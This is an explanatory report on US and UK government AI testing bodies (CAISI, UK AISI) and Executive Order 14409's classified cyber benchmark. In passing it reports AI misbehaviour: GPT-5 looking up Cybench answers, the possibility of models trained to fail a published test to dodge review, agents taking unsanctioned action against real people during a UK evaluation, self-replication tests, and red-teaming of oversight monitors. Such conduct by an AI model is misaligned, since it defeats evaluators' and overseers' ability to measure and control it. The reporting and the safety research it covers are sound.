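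Some individual scores are also open to question. Lambert and Brand (2025) found in *Latest open artifacts (#15)* that CAISI's DeepSeek scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, differed widely from accepted results. CAISI has since acknowledged that it tends to report lower scores on this benchmark than other evaluators do, probably because of how it sets up the test. That would matter less if the setup lowered every model's score equally. CAISI also found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench exercise by looking up the answer online. Even if CAISI had counted all three, they would explain at most 7.5 points of the 33.5-point gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

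The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected to the evaluation of V4 Pro. CAISI's chart showed the American lead growing, whereas an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. The Decoder suggested that the center probably had a political agenda. CAISI could answer a charge of cherry-picking by saying that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. In its next evaluation, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was then roughly six months old. That result is also evidence against a steadily growing lead.

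A larger problem with the security comparison is that part of the gap between 94% and 8% could come from filters added by developers rather than from the models. Ticong reported that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's online service. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, which used a similar setup, CAISI said it tested the American models with the extra filters their developers add for the public, and the Chinese models without any added filters. It warned that tests through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results.

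CAISI used this setup because a company hosting an open-weight model itself would get no filters unless it added them. This justifies warning such a company, but it doesn't establish that Chinese developers train less secure models. GLM-5.2 had no added filters either, and the public hijacking attacks still failed, so the lack of filters probably doesn't explain all of DeepSeek's weakness.

Lutnick also invited criticism by mixing security with commerce, since being slow or expensive doesn't make a model dangerous. When he announced the DeepSeek results, he boasted that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) noted that the evaluation labeled Chinese models "adversary AI".

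The Commerce Department also has power over the companies whose models CAISI tests. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a license to use their software. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, argued that the push for restrictions mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly".

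Still, people who use Chinese models need to know about these weaknesses, and many would struggle to find them alone. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers building on Chinese models had trouble removing the political guidance embedded in them. CEIAS found the same effect on questions unrelated to China. When asked about politically sensitive topics in other countries, Kimi switched to the party's messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. A Slovak company building a news assistant could use these findings and CAISI's hijacking results, even though Lutnick wrote the mandate to protect American interests.

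## The US order of June 2026 and its classified cyber test

CAISI is a civilian agency, so it could publish its tests of Chinese models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a more secretive procedure for new frontier models. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) leads the testing of models against a classified standard that covers only hacking ability. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks.

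### Claude Mythos and the order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the model could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders want to repair. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos to selected partners first, so they could strengthen their defenses before a wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

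Trump did not name Mythos in the order, but the connection is fairly clear. Hindustan Times reported in June that Mythos and similar models had thrown the administration's hands-off approach into disarray. The order's procedure also lets chosen organizations use a dangerous model early, similar to what Anthropic had just done.

An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that Trump settled on about a month. He also added the commerce secretary to the officials the test's drafters must consult. Without that late change, CAISI's parent department would have had no stated role in designing the test.

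The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is meant to protect the United States. Trump promised "an America First cybersecurity effort" and told agencies to defend military and civilian government networks within 30 days. He also wanted better tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. People abroad appear only as adversaries who might steal American technology.

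### Section 3, step by step

Trump gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the procedure for testing models in Section 3 of the order.

The officials' first job was to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". It might resemble the hacking exercises and simulated network attacks that CAISI has used, but the public cannot know whether it does. Officials may share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

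The second step was to choose a threshold on that benchmark. A model that passes it becomes a covered frontier model. Trump wrote that the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read literally, this could mean that the director only sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean that the director also decides which models pass. That reading is more sensible because otherwise nobody would be responsible for designating models.

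A developer may choose to ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may also choose to give the government the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". That period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, a developer could give the NSA a model on 1 March, let a power company and a bank use it from 31 March, and sell it to the public in May.

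The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but Trump set no criteria for who qualifies.

Trump wrote that Section 3 does not authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for a new model. If NSA staff found on day 29 that a model could shut down a regional power grid, they could ask the developer to wait, but Section 3 would give them no power to require a delay.

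CAISI was already testing unreleased models before the order, which brought in security agencies and added a formal review period. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form and described it as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluation before release, which overlooks CAISI's earlier testing.

The bar on licensing also applies only to Section 3, and the government has other powers. By early July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable through export controls. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Because of these actions, developers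 may not feel entirely free to refuse a request for 30 days' access.

### A biology model under Section 3

Suppose a company trains a model on genetic data and laboratory notes. The model can guide a biology student through making a virus more contagious, but it is mediocre at hacking. Suppose also that the secret threshold is 70 points out of 100.

The company asks the government whether the model is covered. Officials run the cyber benchmark, and the model scores 45. It is not a covered frontier model, because the benchmark contains no biology questions. The company can release it the next morning. It has no reason under Section 3 to give the government 30 days with the model, and officials have no part in choosing the first users.

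CAISI could still test the model, since its 2025 mandate includes biosecurity. But the company would have to agree, and CAISI's findings would go through a process separate from the one the president had just created.

If the model had scored 75, the NSA would have designated it for its hacking ability. Officials might then have been able to test it for biological risks too, because Trump did not limit the 30 days to cyber tests. The company could, however, negotiate limits on how they used the model. The biological danger is the same in both cases, but the procedure would detect it only if the model were also good at hacking.

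General-purpose models will often pass the cyber test because developers tend to improve them at many tasks at once. The test is more likely to miss a specialized biology model, or a model that deceives its overseers but is poor at breaking into computers.

### From three named risks to one

Lutnick named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks in 2025, but only cybersecurity can make a model a covered frontier model. Trump did not cancel Lutnick's list, so CAISI kept its broader remit, while the government's most formal procedure for new models covered only cybersecurity.

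This narrow focus is defensible. A month's head start is useful against hacking because a bank can use the model to find and patch its own flaws before criminals get access. A hospital given early access to a biology model could not develop and distribute a vaccine in a month. Cyber tests are also easier to score, since a program either breaks into a test machine or doesn't.

But this explains only why trusted partners should get early access to models that are good at hacking. The government's own 30 days would be just as useful for testing whether a model's refusals stop someone from making a pathogen, and the developer could strengthen those refusals before release.

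The Congressional Research Service warned that narrow criteria could leave gaps in coverage. It also saw the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, toward protection from threats such as cyberattacks.

Trump addressed human control in a separate memorandum on 5 June. He wanted the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This protects intelligence officers who use a model at work, but does not make poor controllability a reason to examine a model before its public release.

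### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that officials had finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that Trump had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official who was asked about this said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

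The next day, officials went over the document with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that outsiders, including allied governments, had to guess at its contents. It could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. Whether Poland qualified, for example, would matter to a Polish hospital that runs the same software as one in Ohio. The Polish hospital would benefit from any patch the software company published, but it might have no chance to look for flaws in its own network first.

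According to leaked contents reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 4 August, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source system with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but officials did not clearly define either of the last two terms. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials asked for models as close as possible to the version the public would get.

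The leaked definition could change the outcome for the biology model. Helping someone make a pathogen is a national security risk in the ordinary sense, so officials might treat the model as covered even though it did not reach the cyber threshold. But the NSA's threshold is in the order, which outranks the framework, and the leaked wording comes from unnamed sources, so a cautious company would have to ask whether its model is covered.

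The review excludes open models. This makes some sense for Chinese models, whose developers would be unlikely to give the NSA early access. But the exclusion also covers American models whose developers plan to publish the weights. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

Officials did not let companies scan or photograph the final document. One source told Axios (*Scoop*, 9 September 2026) that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model. According to the same article, the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models, a gap that the summer's agent break-ins had made obvious.

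The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported. The White House does not appear to have released it since.

### The case for secrecy and who checks the NSA

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the main argument for a classified benchmark: publishing detailed tests of hacking ability could help criminals evaluate and improve their own systems. Secrecy also makes cheating harder, because a developer that wanted to avoid a 30-day review could train its model to fail the exact tasks on a published test.

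Both arguments support hiding the test questions, but they give much less reason to hide the subjects tested, the procedure for appealing a result or the rules for choosing partners. Campus Technology pointed out that customers, researchers and smaller developers cannot tell whether officials apply the rules consistently. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics worry Washington may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

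The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. CAISI's published tests suggest that mistakes happen in such evaluations. Lambert and Brand could question its DeepSeek scores because CAISI had published them. If the NSA made a similar error, it might wrongly clear a dangerous model, and no expert outside a small group would be able to catch the mistake.

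The order provides some checks. Several agencies build the benchmark together, and the NSA director must consult other officials. But nearly all of them work on security or in the White House, so they might well share blind spots.

Mingyan Liu, writing for the federation, proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by the nonprofit MITRE, to assess the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure buildings and experienced staff, and their contracts keep them financially independent of AI developers. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does.

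This would probably catch technical errors. It would do less to limit the influence of the government's own interests, because the research centers depend on federal sponsors and the NSA belongs to the Defense Department. In his June memorandum, Trump also told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so the NSA judges the risks of models that its officers may want to use.

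### How CAISI lost its public role

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times and based on unnamed sources, some officials saw this as a bid by Cairncross and his allies to control testing. Others in the administration were annoyed that a new group seemed to be taking over work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power. A White House spokeswoman said the entire administration was working closely together.

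CAISI kept testing models internally. Since it still published two assessments in July, the instruction to stop was either partial or loosely enforced.

CAISI's influence was slight even inside the government. Transformer reported that CAISI staff seem to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, but that their results had little effect on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. In their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, the developers credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

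Trump issued his order on the term "super intelligence" on 29 September. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the White House presented it alongside a voluntary agreement with AI companies. By the next day NIST, which houses CAISI, had updated its main web page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), though a picture label still referred to "different areas of AI". CAISI changed its name to CAISSI soon afterwards, but this did not alter its tasks or bring back its public reports.

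The plan to move three senior staff members to the White House followed in October. About six months earlier, according to CNA, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage the center. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move.

Supporters told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) also reports that critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to suit technology companies. Outsiders would struggle to judge these claims without published results from before and after the move.

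### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's spy agencies as director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes Trump's aim of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* likewise describes a race that the country intends to win.

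The Force has 120 days to advise the president. MeriTalk (2026) implies that the period began with the announcement, which would make the deadline 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) dates it from the charter's adoption on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February. The work could also run longer or pass to a government agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

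Under the charter, the Force reviews AI risks and how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommends improvements under existing legal powers. Officials expected industry to remain mainly responsible for managing the risks. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also warns against overregulation.

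At its first meeting, the Force agreed to commission the president's science advisers to study AI risk. Stan lists three subjects for the study: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The first two cover most of Lutnick's 2025 list, since chemical weapons could fall under dual use. The third has no counterpart in that list or in the order's cyber test.

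The phrase could refer to loss of control, but it could also mean legal responsibility. Clayton favored holding companies liable for AI agents that break into websites. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk. A study of liability might include little on why a model disobeys or how to prevent it.

White House statements partly support the broader meaning, though they concern the White House accord, an agreement with companies. Its signatories promised to use independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. On 3 December officials met six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that companies would set up controls to "monitor the alignment of models". Such monitoring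 addresses a model's own behavior, even when nobody is misusing it.

Under the statement, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring model safety by 31 December 2026, and should have announced its process for internal controls by the same date. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and a committee of its board should aim to have met to review compliance.

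The White House also confirmed the risk study to the Associated Press, but described it only as a report on risks, without listing the three subjects. Other officials still focused mostly on misuse. The Justice Department created its own task force in October to protect American leadership from misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

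The administration has widened the list of risks it discusses with companies, and probably the list it studies, but the definition of a covered frontier model still depends on hacking ability. The administration also still aims to protect Americans. Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* quotes Clayton as saying that the president wanted a group to ensure "that the interests of the American people are put first".

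The accord also leaves the role of the government's own testers unclear. The companies hire the auditors, and the administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, questioned, in comments to the Associated Press, what part government testing would play if companies relied on their own evaluators.

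### Bills to put the center into law

Congress could settle that question by giving the center its own statute. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee approved in June, would write the center's existing work into law and authorize $20 million a year. According to Transformer, that was the most the committee could authorize, because a procedural rule barred it from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The center had about $15 million for 2026, including a loan from a federal technology fund.

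A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. It would license private organizations to audit AI models, and frontier developers would have to use one, though they could ignore the auditor's advice. By July, a dispute over limits on state AI laws had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in that Congress, so its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

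Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. The choice would probably affect what the center tests. The Energy Department has nuclear weapons expertise and powerful computers, while the State Department might focus more on agreements with other countries.

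A statute would protect the center's tasks from a later commerce secretary, but would not by itself make anyone follow the center's advice. Transformer noted that neither federal officials nor AI companies had any legal duty to listen to the center's staff, and the smaller bill would mostly let the staff continue the same work with more money and security.

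## How the UK institute moved from safety to security

In February 2025 British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it not to focus on bias or freedom of speech. Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name of its US counterpart nearly four months later. The UK institute's research has stayed broader than its new name suggests. By late 2026 its directors were warning the prime minister about loss of control, a risk that the press release announcing the change did not mention.

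### The founding paper of 2023

The institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ministers made it permanent that November, at the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's mission as preventing surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave Parliament the details in the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

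The government's promise to reduce surprise suits a body that can only test and report. Donelan wrote that the institute was not a regulator, would have no responsibility for release decisions and would not declare any system "safe". But it could warn ministers early if, for example, a new model could break into hospital networks.

The mission covered people abroad as well as the British. Donelan called AI's risks "inherently global in nature" and planned to share test results with other countries where companies would deploy the models. She also wanted Britain to become a global hub for safety research, and she expected safer AI to spread faster through the British economy.

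Donelan expected the early tests to cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities.** How much could a model help someone commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or run a large disinformation campaign?
- **Societal impacts.** These included psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy. Staff would study some of them after release, using data on how people used the models.
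- **Safeguards.** Testers would attack a system's protections to find out where they failed.
- **Loss of control.** Could a model deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people tried to intervene?

She defined AI safety as preventing harms of almost any kind, "physical, psychological, social, or economic", to anyone from a single person to the whole world. AI security meant protecting AI systems themselves from attackers. Under these definitions, a terrorist using a chatbot to plan a chemical attack would have been a safety problem, while a spy stealing the chatbot's weights would have been a security problem. When ministers later put "security" in the institute's name, they mostly meant preventing misuse like the terrorist's.

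### What Kyle announced in Munich

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government, announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. Earlier that week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI at a summit in Paris. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes the government's complaint that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance.

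Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference, "We reject the doomsayers and the pessimists." He then argued that Britain could gain AI's economic benefits only if it dealt with the risks.

In that day's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the institute would concentrate on risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects would be how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

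The same press release says that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Donelan had listed bias several times in 2023 but never mentioned freedom of speech, so Kyle was ruling out work on speech that the institute had not taken on. He may have had the US government in mind, though he did not give that as a reason. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* recounts that the US vice president, JD Vance, had just told the Paris summit that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". American officials were soon complaining about censorship.

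He also changed whom the institute was meant to protect. He said the renewed focus would protect "our citizens – and those of our allies" from people who would use AI against them. That group is much smaller than all of humanity, though wider than the one Lutnick named four months later.

Kyle explained his reasons in a letter on 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and wrote that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from" (Kyle, 2025). A British evaluator who found a backdoor in an American model would have clear authority to pursue it, whereas Lutnick mentioned backdoors only in connection with foreign models.

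Loss of control doesn't appear in the press release. Kyle raised it ten days later, at the end of both the letter and a statement to the UK Parliament. He cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He conceded that the full extent of these risks was unknown, but said "we cannot afford to ignore them". In the statement he added that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

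### Had the team always worked on security?

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", but the government's wording makes this hard to judge. According to the press release, national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI. But ten days later Kyle told Parliament that they would "continue to be a driving principle", and that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

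Some evidence supports him. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired both the taskforce and the institute, agreed that its focus "from the start has been on security". BusinessCloud reported that the taskforce's advisory board included people from national security. Donelan had argued in 2023 that only governments could run tests related to national security, because they required very sensitive knowledge.

Kyle's claim is wrong as a description of the mandate, though. Donelan made societal harms one of the four testing areas, and she suggested research on finding bias in training data and on assistants that show people only what they already agree with. BusinessCloud reported at the launch that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, which it called the most unlikely risk.

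Neither Kyle nor Hogarth said how many staff had worked on bias before 2025. If hardly anyone had, the renaming would have interrupted very little work. It would still have made a bias project much harder to start, because a researcher proposing one in 2024 could cite the founding paper in support, while a year later a manager could use Kyle's letter to reject it.

### Who measures bias now

The change quickly drew criticism. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies AI and society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and thought neglecting the problem could turn the public against the technology. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that he accepted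 national security as an essential duty of government, but said somebody still had to study how AI affects inequality, jobs and the environment.

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organization, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He was more worried about who would decide what data goes into AI models, and feared the government would leave this to the largest internet companies.

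Kyle answered that other parts of his department already dealt with bias. He pointed Onwurah to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on technical and social remedies for discrimination, and to the department's program on AI assurance, meaning checks that an AI system works as it should.

This is a reasonable way to divide work in a government, but it leaves a gap. A benefits office might use a frontier model to choose which claims to investigate for fraud, and the model might pick claimants with foreign surnames twice as often as others. UK AISI could test whether criminals can use that model to commit benefit fraud, but the discrimination would fall to the teams Kyle named. He did not suggest that either team could examine a frontier model before its release, which UK AISI can do under its agreements with developers.

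The minister's promise that his department would handle bias became harder to check in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, and the department for culture and media took over the work on misinformation and disinformation. Officials did not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance. *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, reported that one function meant to build public trust and safety in AI systems had no confirmed department. The work may well have continued.

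Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, worried instead about the security work itself. AI companies were starting to sell frontier models for military and intelligence use, and Khlaaf (2025) argued that these models have cyber vulnerabilities and can leak the sensitive data they train on. She welcomed signs that the institute might look into this, but feared that it would apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" under "the banner of security" and so vouch for the models before they were ready. She wanted evaluators whom industry partnerships could not influence.

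On the day he renamed the institute, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services, which helped Khlaaf's case. The Sovereign AI unit, a different government team, had arranged the agreement, but the same minister was now responsible for testing Anthropic's models and for a partnership with the company. Against her case, Donelan had ruled out declaring any system "safe", and UK AISI has published results that reflect poorly on the industry. By the end of 2025 its testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many subjects, in every frontier model they tried, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. Khlaaf's point about independence is harder to answer, because UK AISI needs the companies' permission to test their unreleased models.

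### What the institute tested after the change

UK AISI published its first broad account of its results in December 2025, ten months after the renaming. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the subjects as cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and "human influence". Because the results cover two years of tests, many of them predate Kyle's announcement.

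In 2023 the best models could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models had begun to complete cyber tasks that normally require at least ten years' experience.

For biology, testers compared people using AI models with people using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with a model were almost five times more likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, and that the institute checked this in a real laboratory. The ratio doesn't show how often people succeeded, because an increase from 2% to 10% and one from 15% to 75% would both produce roughly this ratio.

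Both subjects were on Kyle's list. The institute also tested for signs of loss of control, which it called "hypothetical but potentially catastrophic". The AI Security Institute said one of its priorities is to track the abilities a model would need before people could lose control of it. Staff measure general autonomy with software tasks. Models completed more than 40% of the tasks that take a person about an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. Staff also run simplified tests of whether a model can carry out AI research and copy itself.

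The self-copying tests are part of RepliBench, a benchmark that breaks self-copying into smaller abilities, such as obtaining computing power or passing an identity check, and tests each in a controlled setting. BABL AI reports that the overall success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025.

The institute found that the improvements came "only in controlled, simplified environments" and considered real-world replication unlikely at the time, so the 60% figure does not mean a model could copy itself across the internet 60% of the time. Part of the reason is that copying may require several successes in a row. If it takes five steps and a model has a 60% chance at each, the model will complete all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). With up to three attempts at each step, its chance of finishing rises to about 72%. Neither figure is a forecast, because real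 steps are not independent like this and a failed attempt might alert somebody. But together they show why an evaluator would take the trend seriously without treating 60% as the likelihood of real-world replication.

The UK government attached a similar warning to all the results, saying they came from "controlled tests, not real-world use" (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, 2025).

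In 2026 the AI Security Institute continued to work on both named and unnamed risks. By May it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks. The institute reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier projections. In May it also published a study of whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and agreed to work with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and "societal resilience", roughly how well a society copes with the effects of AI.

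By July the institute's Control Red Team was attacking the monitors that developers use internally to catch models misbehaving. If a model could sabotage its developer's code without the monitor detecting it, the developer would lose one of its main ways of staying in control.

The AI Security Institute also had an incident of its own during what it called a routine cyber evaluation, when AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It disclosed the episode and said it had begun to act on it. The evaluators had set out to measure hacking ability, one of the risks Kyle had named, but found evidence of agents acting outside their instructions, which he had added only as an afterthought.

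### What the 2025 wording requires

Much of this work would have fitted the founding paper better than Kyle's texts.

| Subject | Donelan's paper, November 2023 | Kyle's texts, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not by name, though cybercrime was there | Yes, with a new criminal misuse team |
| Loss of control | Yes, with examples of what to test | Only in the letter and statement, without examples |
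| Persuasion and disinformation | Yes | No |
| Psychological harm | Yes | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Ruled out |
| Freedom of speech | No | Ruled out |

A director who stopped testing whether AI models can help with pathogens or hacking would clearly be ignoring the minister. Ministers have since committed money to these subjects too, promising £100 million in October 2026 for a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats, The Straits Times reported.

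The institute's work on loss of control is less secure. Kyle told Parliament that the institute would be "critical" to dealing with risks from the models themselves, a stronger assurance than Lutnick ever gave his staff. But Kyle did not ask for any particular test, so a director could close RepliBench, commission an occasional paper on autonomy and still claim to have followed his statement.

Whether the institute works on persuasion depends almost entirely on its own discretion. Donelan's paper covered both a foreign state using chatbots to sway a British election and a companion app that talks lonely customers into spending more than they can afford. Kyle promised protection from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". That would cover the election interference but not obviously the app, since its maker is not attacking Britain.

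So far the staff appear to have made broad use of their freedom. They could lose it without a change to the mandate, as their American colleagues did when White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing.

### A new mission and no new powers

The institute's stated mission has changed again since Kyle's announcement. The AI Safety Institute's *About us* includes the 2023 line about surprise "to the UK and humanity". By November 2026, the government's page for the AI Security Institute gave its mission as to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" and to develop and test ways to reduce those risks.

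This sentence does not specify who is to be protected. Officials removed humanity without substituting British citizens, and "governments" is plural. They also did not limit the risks to security, so the mission, read alone, could include bias. But Kyle's exclusion is more specific, and ministers do not seem to have withdrawn it. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri want the institute to help build a British industry of AI auditors. They treat it as "a security research body" and write that even this commercial role would require "a conscious political decision" to widen the mandate.

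Whatever its mandate, UK AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access returned after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. But the institute said that month that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

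On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about access to frontier systems, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Kyle had told the institute to test models wherever they came from, but for those 17 days where a model came from affected whether the institute could test it.

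Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". On the same day, the government set out plans that included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans gave regulators no new powers, set no deadlines and placed no duties on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A duty to report incidents was still under consideration, and it might fall on hospitals and power companies that suffered an attack instead of the developer whose model carried it out.

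A few days later the government may have gone further than she expected. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that ministers proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Smith's article is an opinion piece, and the prime minister's office did not mention a power to test models when it described the bill six weeks later. Its description covered essential services, data centers and reporting of serious attacks within 24 hours.

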